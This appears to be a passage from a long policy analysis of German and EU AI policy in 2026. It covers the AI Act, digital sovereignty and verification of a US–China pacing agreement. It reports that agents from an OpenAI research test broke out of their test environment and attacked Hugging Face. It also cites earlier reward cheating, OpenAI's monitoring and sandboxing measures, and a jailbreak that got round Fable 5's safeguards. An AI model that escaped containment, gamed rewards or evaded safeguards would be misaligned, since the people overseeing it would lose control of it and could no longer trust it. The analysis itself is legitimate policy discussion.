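The claim that the threat was "completely new" is more debatable. Machines have cheated for reward before. OpenAI's example is a boat-racing game from about a decade ago, in which an AI player kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the course. Hugging Face also wrote that the industry had been forecasting an attack by autonomous agents.

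The attack was new in that nobody had intended it. Hugging Face at first assumed a hostile party was responsible. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and wondered whether the attacker was using a commercial model with its protections disabled or an open model that had none. The agents actually came from a routine test at one of the best-known AI companies. A cyber agency that watches criminals and foreign intelligence services would not normally watch for attacks from such a test, so the ministry's phrase is defensible from a security authority's point of view, though it came a little late.

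### What new policy could mean

The incident suggests several kinds of rule, including a duty to report. For several days, Hugging Face and OpenAI each knew only half of what had happened, and an authority that received reports from both could have connected them sooner. But reporting only works if a company understands what it has seen, and the OpenAI team that noticed odd behaviour in May did not trigger an adequate response. The AI Act imposes its own duties on serious incidents, but METR's request for independent investigators goes beyond filing a report.

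Governments could also set containment standards that specify how strictly a developer must isolate a test, what it must monitor while the test runs, and who can stop it. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, US Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that names the incident and would require large developers to be technically able to throttle their systems, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* (2026). Such a switch limits the damage only once somebody notices a problem, which OpenAI did not do until July 19.

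Requiring outside testing before internal use would be the most demanding rule and would fit this case best, because the model behind most of the attack was never meant for the public. A law that requires tests only before a product's release would not have applied to it.

Germany has taken up part of the testing. In April, its cybersecurity agency, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), had not yet been able to test Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds weaknesses in software. BSI president Claudia Plattner said the office had learned how the model works from conversations with the developers, according to *Germany’s cyber agency alarmed by AI tool from the US* (2026). On 8 June, the National Security Council decided to set up a German AI Safety and Security Institute. The government formally announced the institute on 31 August, two weeks before the ministry's statement.

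The decision to create the institute came before the Hugging Face incident, so the institute is not a response to it. It has started as a "virtual" body that draws on staff at the BSI and the Federal Network Agency (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026, *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*). It is meant to evaluate advanced models and advise the government, and it has no regulatory powers. Its first task seems to be mainly cybersecurity. Proposals in the German debate would add the risk of losing control of AI and biological and chemical risks, but the government has not settled the scope.

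The lack of powers is deliberate. Developers may share confidential models more willingly with scientists than with a regulator, and Pralle and colleagues warn that even the present arrangement could deter them, because both host agencies also enforce rules. But without powers, the institute depends on invitations. It could not have insisted on examining OpenAI's research model, and might not have known that the model existed. The nearest thing to containment rules in the descriptions of the institute is a proposal that it help develop technical standards. Of the three kinds of rule, Germany has begun on testing, though without the power to demand it, and has left incident reporting mostly to European law.

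OpenAI has made more changes than any government has required. By late August it had locked away the research model, paused some training and put its largest planned training run on hold. It was also monitoring the written reasoning of all models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they used tools in reinforcement learning (training by reward) or in tests. After the most severe alerts, staff were to pause the activity unless they could show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

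OpenAI was also building more isolated sandboxes and stronger barriers between risky work and the internet, so that a single breach would not let an agent out. It was investing in automation so that its own models could test those barriers continuously. In training, it was rewarding models for stopping safely or asking for clarification when a task is broken or impossible, the situation that started the trouble in July. The company eventually wants monitoring that can shut down severe cases without waiting for a person. OpenAI set these rules itself and can change them.

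## What does Germany want for AI in Europe?

The German government wants Europe to build more AI of its own, and it wants European rules that don't hold that work back. The digital ministry gave digital sovereignty as its reason for rejecting a halt. Europeans had seen the risk of relying on American AI three months earlier, in June 2026, when the US government cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two newest models. Almost three weeks passed before ordinary European customers could use one of them again. Both of Germany's aims are older than the suspension, but it made building more AI in Europe much easier to argue for.

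### The June suspension

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. It offered Fable 5, which has strong safeguards, to everyone. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic released it only to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

That Friday, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order cited national security but gave no details. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, a US official confirmed that it came from the Commerce Department.

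Americans could still legally use the models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its older models stayed available.

The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that many weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the same exploit. If this is right, the order denied Europeans a capability they could still get from a Chinese developer. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, though it said the Commerce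 Department's AI testing centre agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

The US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, but Anthropic was still talking to the government about access to Mythos 5 for its foreign partners. People in Europe who might have used Mythos 5, the stronger model, to defend networks therefore had to wait longer than the American users.

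Anthropic made concessions to get the restrictions lifted. It trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses more harmless coding requests. It promised US officials early access to future models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and staff to help test them. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

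The practical damage in Europe was probably modest, because the outage was short and the older models kept working, though the British MP Al Carns complained that British researchers had been studying the model and hospitals had been piloting it (Rennolds, 2026, *'Wake-up call'*). Politicians were more alarmed by how easily it had happened. A foreign government acted on a Friday evening without spelling out its security concern, then settled the terms of the models' return with an American company. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, called AI an infrastructure "that others can unplug". In Berlin, Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt said that Germany had to help shape the technology or it could quickly end up "among the victims" (Kaufmann, 2026, *Europe races to close AI gap with the US*).

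### Building or buying

VivaTech, a large technology conference in Paris, opened five days after the American order. The French and German economy and digital ministers made their joint call to action at the opening. "This is no longer an access debate," Wildberger said there, Davies reports. He argued that rules can change overnight and that sovereignty means still being able to act when they do.

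Not everyone agreed that the debate about access was over. European researchers saw the suspension as a warning but drew opposite conclusions from it, according to The Decoder. Some wanted massive joint investment in European AI. Others thought Europe could not compete and should secure access to American models through contracts and trade policy. Wildberger clearly favoured building. Merz, who was hoping for co-ordination with Washington on access at the G7 summit that same week, seemed to be hedging. A country can do both, and probably should, but securing access by agreement depends on Washington keeping its word, while building European AI is a precaution in case it doesn't.

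Wildberger has never proposed doing without American technology. Rinke and Murray report in *EU need for 'digital sovereignty' does not mean protectionism, German minister says* that he said in October 2025 that US companies were far ahead in AI and Germany would need them as partners. He wanted German companies to be able to choose, for instance, where they store data and who runs the infrastructure. In Paris he called sovereignty "openness from a position of strength".

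Kaufmann quotes a more exact definition from Bernhard Rohleder, the head of Bitkom, who says a country is digitally sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can decide for itself where to get the rest. By that standard, Germany needs enough alternatives that no single supplier, or supplier's government, can cut off its access to AI, but it does not need its own Fable 5.

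### The projects and the money

Germany's most concrete target is for computing capacity. In March 2026 the government presented plans to at least quadruple the country's capacity for AI data processing by 2030 (Rinke and Burger, 2026, *Germany’s Merz says industrial AI needs less stringent EU regulation*). The plans are meant to encourage investment, so the result depends largely on companies. Wildberger repeated the target in Paris and said Germany was also working on a sovereign cloud.

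More data centres in Germany would let companies run a different model if Washington again restricted one, but they would help less if it restricted hardware. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From VivaTech 2026* (2026) points out that the "sovereign" data centres Nvidia promoted in Europe in 2025 would use Nvidia's chips and software, both under American corporate and legal control. Chips already installed would presumably keep working, but a fourfold expansion needs a steady supply of new ones.

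The best-known Franco-German project brings AI into public administration. In November 2025 the two governments announced that they intended to form a partnership with Mistral and SAP, the German business software company, according to BMDS's *France and Germany Join Forces with Mistral AI and SAP SE* (2025). The plan has four parts:

- a shared system, with AI built in, for running an administration's finances and other internal business;
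- automation of financial work such as sorting invoices and checking accounts;
- AI agents that help civil servants make decisions and help citizens fill in forms or find out what they are entitled to;
- joint laboratories and staff training.

Ministers from both countries would chair the board that steers the work. The partners set a mid-2026 deadline for a binding agreement, which would also settle the financing, and planned to introduce selected uses between 2026 and 2030. The announcement included no funding figure. In it, David Amiel, the French minister for state reform, said that organisations outside Europe design, run or control more than four fifths of the digital tools "we" depend on.

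The partnership fits Wildberger's view that the state can help mainly by being a customer. During the week of VivaTech, he urged European governments to become early customers of European technology companies, The Innovator reports. A young company with a government contract can borrow, hire and improve its product, and the government gets a supplier that is subject to European law. The project is achievable because an AI that sorts invoices doesn't need to be near the frontier, but for the same reason it won't do much to close the gap with the American companies.

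German and French partners launched two smaller initiatives at VivaTech. Wildberger and his French counterpart, Anne Le Hénanff, set up a Forum for the Future. It will first compile a catalogue of sovereign alternatives for public buyers and develop a method for measuring what digital dependence costs businesses, according to BMDS's *Franco-German Forum for the Future* (2026). A day later, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence and its French counterpart, Inria, signed an agreement on a joint AI centre, announced in DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026). The centre was due to start operating by the end of the year. Both initiatives are useful, but the catalogue may have few AI products to list, since Reuters' *Europe frets about U.S. AI as tech world flocks to France* (2026) described alternatives to American AI as scarce.

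Europe is far behind in AI investment. In September 2025, Mistral announced that it had raised about €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion. Fortune (2026) reported that by June 2026 it was in talks to raise another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May, roughly forty times as much.

Lennart Kuhn of the German AI research centre told Kaufmann that overtaking the United States in the short term is not the key question. He thinks a company like Mistral can win on data sovereignty, legal compliance and control over infrastructure. He may well be right about customers such as tax offices and hospitals, but his argument is hard to reconcile with the ministry's objection in its statement of 14 September. If Europe mainly needs dependable tools that it controls, slower progress at the frontier in California would do it little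 harm. The objection makes more sense given the larger ambition Wildberger described in July, for European systems to compete at the frontier. The projects Germany has announced so far mostly serve the smaller goal of providing dependable tools under European control.

Germany contributes to some of Europe's strength lower down the supply chain. In a study cited by The Innovator, the policy organisation The Future Society lists the optics that Carl Zeiss makes for the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines, Linde's industrial gases, and Siemens's roughly 13% share of chip design software. The Future Society also concluded that almost all frontier models come from the United States and China. It counted 92 separate AI initiatives by the European Commission and argued that Europe needs to decide which layers of the technology it must control and which it can safely buy.

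### What the AI Act requires of frontier developers

The other half of German policy concerns rules, above all the AI Act. The Act regulates most AI according to its use. For example, a system that screens job applicants counts as high-risk, and its maker must meet strict requirements. General-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, have separate rules.

Every company that offers such a model in the European Union must document it, inform the businesses that build on it, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. The makers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models "with systemic risk", must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing one. They must test the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would, and assess and reduce its large-scale risks. They must also report serious incidents and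 protect the model against theft. The Act as adopted in 2024 presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Mistral have signed it, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Mistral's signature shows that the rules are not only for American companies.

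The European Commission, rather than national governments, enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office. The duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not investigate or fine companies (Soares, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, 2026). It gained those powers on 2 August 2026, six weeks before the German statement. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a company to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (WSGR, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

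The European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" its first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. It says this approach will not change in August.

When the ministry called for new policy on AI that escapes its test environment, European law already required developers of the most advanced models to look for such risks and report serious incidents. These rules only partly fit July's break-in. The Act applies to companies that place models on the European market, wherever those companies are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), but most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were copies of a research model that OpenAI had no plans to sell.

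### What the EU changed in 2025 and 2026

In November 2025 the Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act through a package called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament approved the amended text on 16 June 2026, four days after the American order, by 423 votes to 57 with 174 abstentions. Parliament wanted the high-risk rules to apply only after technical standards and other help for companies were ready (*Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading*, 2026). The EU published the final law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), on 24 July, and it took effect three days later.

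| Rules | Original date | Date after the 2026 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on makers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent | None | December 2026 |

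The delays affect many companies because high-risk uses are spread across the economy. But *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, points out that the EU rolled back nothing that was already in force. The new law also added prohibitions and shortened the grace period for marking AI-generated content from six months to three. The 2026 changes weakened the Act for AI in hiring and lifts, but not for frontier models.

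The change that matters most to German industry is that the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI in machines. The Commission will instead write health and safety requirements for such AI under the EU's separate law on machinery, according to the Council's announcement in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The official reason is that the two laws might overlap, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards, says the change came at short notice and was contentious for a long time. Machine makers are still regulated, and how much the change helps them depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

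### Merz, Klingbeil and Wildberger

Merz had asked for something like this when he opened the Hannover Messe, Germany's big industrial fair, on 19 April. He promised to push for lighter AI rules in the EU and, where possible, to free industrial AI from a regulatory "straightjacket". He thought industrial AI needed more freedom than consumer AI, and expected it to raise productivity and cut costs. European negotiators agreed on the Omnibus less than three weeks later. German pressure probably helped, although other countries also have machine makers and may have wanted the same change.

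Finance minister Lars Klingbeil, a Social Democrat and vice-chancellor in the coalition led by Merz's conservatives, sounded quite different from Merz. On 26 May he called the struggle over regulation a "battle" in which Europe must "really go on the offensive", according to Daily Sabah's *Germany urges Europe to take 'offensive' approach on AI regulation* (2026). He said Europe was perhaps the only place apart from the United States that could effectively regulate AI. He did not want Elon Musk or the investor Peter Thiel to decide the future of digitalisation, and he was open to a digital tax.

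Merz and Klingbeil disagree less than the headlines suggest. Merz was thinking about German factories, while Klingbeil, answering a question about a papal encyclical on AI, was thinking about the political power of American billionaires. A government can exempt robot arms from paperwork and still regulate the social network X strictly. Klingbeil also wanted "strong European players", a goal Merz and Wildberger would gladly support. Merz and Klingbeil would probably clash over a law that affected both German manufacturers and the American billionaires, such as one on general-purpose models that the manufacturers build into their machines.

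Wildberger is closer to Merz. At a European summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin in November 2025, he complained that regulation was too complicated and infrastructure not good enough, according to heise's *European Digital Summit*. He said AI could become Europe's "comeback". His argument about rules is broader than the chancellor's, since complicated rules burden companies that build language models as well as those that build lathes. It is also vaguer, because "smarter regulation" could mean fewer duties or the same duties with shorter forms.

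Merz wanted relief for industry, Klingbeil wanted to limit the power of technology companies, and Wildberger wanted growth. None of the three was talking about frontier safety on these occasions. The Hugging Face incident then forced the government to talk about a different kind of risk. The September statement contains both this new worry and the old economic policy, which may be why its parts do not fit together very neatly.

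### Who supervises AI in Germany

The AI Act requires each member state to appoint authorities to supervise AI systems on its territory. Germany moved to do this in February 2026, when Wildberger promised "a lean AI oversight structure clearly focused on the needs of the economy" and no "bloated bureaucracy", as Kaufmann reports. The plan relies heavily on the Federal Network Agency, which already supervises telecommunications and energy networks.

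Using an existing agency is reasonable, since a new one would have needed years to hire people. But "focused on the needs of the economy" is an odd way to describe a supervisor that must also protect people from the companies it supervises. Wildberger did mention safe AI alongside growth and innovation, so he may have chosen the phrase only to suit his audience.

The German arrangement makes little difference for frontier models, because the AI Office supervises them and many of the products that developers build on their own models, such as chatbots. National authorities supervise some exceptions, including AI used in law enforcement, border management, the courts and financial institutions. Germany's new AI Safety and Security Institute can study frontier models only if developers let it. German officials would have to ask Brussels to force a company to give access to a model.

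This makes it more puzzling that reports of the ministry's statement don't mention the AI Act. The Act is the most powerful tool any European government has over frontier AI. It had come into full effect only six weeks earlier, and Germany has a say in the EU, which created it.

### Berlin and Brussels in the same week

The European Commission also reacted to Amodei's essay on Monday 14 September. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU favoured innovation in AI, but that companies had to prove their services were safe for citizens if they wanted to operate in the bloc, according to The Jerusalem Post's *EU demands proof of safety from AI firms amid debate over development*. He was responding to a question about speed, but took no position on whether AI should advance more slowly.

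Under the AI Act, companies that make general-purpose models assess the risks themselves, and the AI Office can check their work and intervene. Unlike drug makers, they do not need an official's approval before release, so Regnier's word "prove" slightly overstates what the law requires. The office could use its new powers to come close to demanding proof in a particular case, but it would have to decide to do so.

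Two days later the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, went much further in her State of the Union speech in Strasbourg. She said the EU would arrange a discussion with the major AI laboratories on how public authorities could support their efforts "to pace the frontier" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union address*). She did not give a date or name the companies she would invite. The choice of companies would matter, because the day before her speech Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued that competition already gives laboratories a reason to build safely.

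Von der Leyen argued that the chief executives of the most advanced companies had said it was time to slow down on "self-recursive models", and that if the people developing the technology thought so, "then we should be too". This argument is weak on its own, because companies also say that many rules are unnecessary, and the Commission does not usually defer to them on that. But she did single out recursive self-improvement, which is Amodei's main reason for pacing and which the German ministry apparently did not mention.

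Von der Leyen offered to talk to companies even though her officials had just gained the power to investigate them. The AI Act lets the Commission deal with the risks of a particular model but gives it no power to set a pace for the whole industry. If she wanted an industry-wide pace, she had to persuade the companies or propose a new law, and talking to them is quicker.

Berlin and Brussels did not strictly contradict each other, since the ministry rejected a halt and von der Leyen did not ask for one. Both also wanted international cooperation, but they emphasized different partners. The ministry said effective oversight needed the United States and China. Von der Leyen promised closer cooperation on safety with Canada, the United Kingdom and other like-minded countries, according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Her group could start work sooner,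 although most of the leading AI companies are based outside it.

Still, the tone differed. The ministry's remarks gave the impression that Europe saw the debate about slowing down mainly as a threat to its chances of catching up. Two days later the president of the European Commission, a German Christian Democrat like Merz and Wildberger, presented it as something for public authorities to help with. This was probably easier for her because she did not have to answer for a national industry.

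### Lighter rules at home, stronger oversight abroad

Germany has asked for lighter AI rules in Europe and supports stronger oversight of AI worldwide. Whether these positions conflict depends partly on which AI systems each one covers.

The strongest argument for Germany's position is that it wants looser rules and stricter oversight for different systems. A camera that checks welds on a production line will not escape its test environment and break into another company's systems. Merz wanted to exempt this kind of industrial AI from the Act, and the EU then delayed or moved the rules for it while leaving the duties on frontier models unchanged.

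Germany can also reasonably refuse to take a step alone that it would accept if every country took it. A fishing country may support catch limits for a whole sea but keep fishing until they exist, because stopping alone would ruin its fishermen and save very few fish. Europe develops little of the world's frontier AI, so a halt only in Europe would harm it a lot and make the world hardly any safer. On this view, the ministry's remarks that a halt is not viable for Europe and that oversight needs the United States and China are parts of the same argument.

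The June suspension adds another reason for Europe to have its own models, one directly tied to oversight. Overseeing a model requires being able to examine it, and when Washington barred foreign nationals from Fable 5, the ban included foreign safety researchers. Had the AI Office's powers been in force that week, Anthropic could have faced a European demand for access and an American order forbidding it. With its own models, Europe would at least have people with experience of how such systems behave, and something to offer in exchange for access to other models.

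Critics can reply that industrial and frontier AI are becoming harder to tell apart, because manufacturers increasingly build on general-purpose models. An AI agent that runs part of a factory may have a frontier model inside it, which makes it a harder case than the welding camera. The AI Office would still supervise the developer of that model, but Merz wanted to loosen the rules for the machine around it, where a mistake could injure somebody.

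The fishing argument also has a weakness, because any country that is behind can use it. China can say it cannot slow down while the United States is ahead, and American companies say they cannot slow down while China is close. If "not viable for us" is a good enough reason for Europe, it is hard to tell China that the same reason is a bad one. Some party has to accept a disadvantage first, or at least promise to accept it when others do, and the reports of the ministry's statement contain no such promise.

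Worldwide rules for frontier models would place a heavy burden on the United States and China but very little on Germany, which currently has no company at the frontier. Negotiators in both countries will notice that the German government finds European rules too complicated for its own companies while recommending stricter rules for American and Chinese ones.

On balance, the German position is consistent, mainly because the 2026 changes left the frontier duties intact. It would be much harder to defend if a European company reached the frontier, as Wildberger wants. Two governments would take pride in that company and buy from it for their administrations, but it would also be the sort of developer whose models the ministry thinks someone should oversee. Mistral could be the first such company. The AI Office can already investigate it under the same rules as OpenAI. If the office ever orders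 Mistral to hold back a model, the German government will have to decide whether overseeing frontier AI matters more to it than supporting a European developer.

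## Why would global oversight need the US and China?

The agencies reported the ministry's claim about the two countries without any argument for it. A good argument would rest on where companies build the most capable models and on incentives, since neither country has much reason to slow down if it can't tell whether the other has. The need to include the US is hard to deny because of the models and chips located there. China has far less computing power and its models trail by some months, so the case for including it depends more on incentives.

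### Where the models and the chips are

Since 2022, 72% of the world's new AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to an October estimate in *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, including machines outside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent from companies like these, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

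Europe has roughly 5% of the world's AI computing power, a figure that Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes rather than measures. *Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) puts Europe's working capacity at the start of 2026 at about 123,000 H100-equivalents, against roughly 1.4 million in the United States. (One H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip.) The paper's American total is lower than Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI alone, so it must count more narrowly, but a ratio of one to eleven still shows a large gap. If Europe completes all its confirmed and likely projects, the ratio could improve to about one to six by 2030. Germany used to be a leader in supercomputing, but Epoch AI found that by May 2025 it played only a marginal role in large AI computing clusters, as did France and Japan.

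Europe 2031 puts China's share at 11.5% by electricity use but only about 5% by computing power, because Chinese chips need more electricity for the same work. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, which makes China's best-known AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

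The gap between American and Chinese models is much smaller than the gap in chips. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's capabilities index was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven. In April 2026 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, judged that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind.

Then in July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one comparison of coding skills. Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government testers found K3 far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI, the American tester, cautions that its estimate rests on a single benchmark with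 41 tasks. Overall, this evidence fits a Chinese lag of some months that varies by skill better than it fits the Axios headline.

China matters to oversight even though its models are some months behind American ones. If only American companies were supervised, each dangerous capability would probably reappear within a year or so in a Chinese model that no outsider had examined. Many Chinese models are also open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models from any country trailed the best closed ones by only four months on average, according to Epoch AI.

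Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for a larger American lead, points out that users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and that only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025. Anthropic competes with these developers, but the government testers reported a similar problem, since K3 helped with offensive hacking without objection. There are also many Chinese developers to supervise, and only Beijing has authority over all of them. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of Chinese ones.

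### To pace or to race

A simple example with illustrative numbers shows why neither the US nor China may want to slow down first. Suppose each can either slow down or race. If both slow down, each gets 6 points, because it enjoys most of AI's benefits and has time to make the technology safe. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 8 for its commanding lead, and the other gets 0.

Racing earns a government 8 instead of 6 if its rival paces, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Each government does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although both would have got 6 by pacing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when neither government is reckless or hostile.

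| One power's choice, and its rival's | Points with no verification | Points if inspectors catch half of all cheating | Points if both fear accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, rival paces | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Race, rival paces | 8 | 5 | 5 |
| Pace, rival races | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Race, rival races | 2 | 2 | −4 |

Verification makes a secret race less rewarding. If inspectors have a one in two chance of catching a cheat early enough for the other side to start racing too, the cheat gets 8 half the time and 2 half the time. That averages 5, which is less than the 6 it would get by keeping its word. If the chance of being caught in time is *p*, cheating is worth 8 − 6*p*, which falls below 6 once *p* is more than one third, so inspectors can be far from perfect and still make cheating the worse choice.

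Inspectors have to catch more cheating when there is more to win. If racing alone were worth 20 points, because AI had begun to improve itself quickly and a short lead could become permanent, they would have to catch nearly four cheats in five, and they would have less time to do it. Verification also doesn't guarantee that anyone starts pacing. A government that expects its rival to race still does better by racing (2 points against 1), so each needs some reason to think the other will pace too.

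A shared fear of accidents can do more. Suppose both governments believe that each power that races will reduce both sides' payoffs by an expected 3 points. Racing alone then yields 5 instead of 8, and racing together yields −4 for each. Pacing becomes the better choice whatever the rival does, even without inspectors. With these numbers, this holds as long as the expected damage is more than 2 points per racing power. Both governments must share the fear, because if only one does, it paces and the other takes the lead. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident might therefore do more for an agreement than any inspection device, provided that it convinces both Washington and Beijing that racing risks accidents that would harm them both.

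In reality, the two powers are not equal. A country that is well ahead can pace its AI development alone for a while before its rival catches up, so its result in that case would be better than 0. Anthropic makes a similar argument in its May paper. It says a neck-and-neck race would make governments reluctant to regulate, and it wants the United States to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly because it expects talks with China to go best from that position.

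But if pacing means China stays one or two years behind, Beijing may value a joint slowdown at only 1 point, less than the 2 it gets from a race. No amount of inspection would then make the deal attractive to Beijing, and Washington would have to offer something else, such as better access to chips. The German ministry has a similar worry about Europe falling further behind.

### What inspectors would have to check

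An agreement could start by counting chips, using sales records from TSMC and Nvidia, because so few companies make them. Chips that have already been smuggled would be harder to count. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought chips with the computing power of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China through 2025. Its middle figure is 660,000, or about a third of all China's AI computing power. Epoch AI made one estimate from reports of chips leaving the legal supply chain and another from the resale market inside China, and the two overlap but don't match.

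The middle figure is slightly more than the computing power that Epoch AI estimates SpaceX's AI business was using at the end of 2025. The missing chips could therefore equip a frontier developer if somebody combined them, and they might not have to be in one building. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele say that distributed training, which lets separate data centres work as one, has matured quickly since 2023. They recommend it as a way for Europe to pool its scattered chips, but a government could also use it to hide a large training run across many small sites.

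A chip count also becomes a less reliable measure of capability as developers learn to build capable models with less computing power. Stanford HAI gives the example of OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model that matched xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks although it is nearly 90 times smaller.

Large data centres are harder to hide than chips because they need a great deal of power and cooling. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates the size of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia at about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts. The estimate is based on satellite images, a model of the site's cooling equipment, company disclosures and knowledge of the chips, so the researchers didn't need permission to enter the site. Satellite images can't show whether the machines are training a new model or answering customers' questions, which would matter most for a pacing agreement.

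To find that out, inspectors need equipment inside the building. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by a hardware company that builds such equipment, lists some claims that a country might have to prove:

- Certain computers only run finished models and don't train new ones.
- The model running on them is the one that passed an agreed set of tests.
- A training run uses the agreed code and data.

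One way to check is recomputation, in which inspectors record some of the traffic between the chips, repeat that part of the calculation on machines they trust, and compare the results. Other tools measure electricity use or confirm that a computer's memory is empty. The owner would reveal only information relevant to the claim and keep the model's weights and customers' data secret.

Embedded evaluators can notice things that no device will detect, such as what a research team is trying to achieve, and employees can talk to them. Some rules are easier for them to check than others. For example, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. Auditors could check those shares fairly directly.

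The group's other idea is to bar models from helping with AI research until perhaps nine months after they finish training. (Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days.) To enforce this rule, auditors would have to look at what a model is doing and decide whether it counts as AI research, a judgment that is much easier to dispute.

### How much of this is ready

Outsiders can already estimate the size and location of big data centres. Evaluators have also begun work at Anthropic, but the company invited them, and an agreement with China would need something similar inside dozens of Chinese developers.

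The devices for checking what chips are doing are still at the pilot stage, even according to Amodo, which has an interest in sounding optimistic about them. In summer 2026 Amodo was building a recomputation system on one rack of Nvidia chips, while a frontier company uses the equivalent of a million or more such chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, was running a few racks on which a government-funded team tries to defeat the tools and publishes the results, including the failures.

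The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives a similar impression in its response to the July letter from AI company employees. It recommends a consortium of government and industry to develop verification, shared hardware for testing it, prize competitions, and building one fully verifiable data centre, presumably the first.

The US and China could already roughly verify compliance with an agreement on large data centres, but they could not yet verify a limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, at least not without letting each other's inspectors into their most valuable companies.

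### Could Europe use its market instead?

One objection to the ministry is that Europe doesn't need Washington's permission to regulate American companies, since the AI Act already binds those that want European customers. OpenAI may find it simpler to build one version that complies with the Act for all its customers. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) reports that, after von der Leyen's speech, sceptics in the European Parliament noted that most leading AI developers are based outside Europe. This matters less for products sold in Europe, because the AI Office's powers cover foreign companies too.

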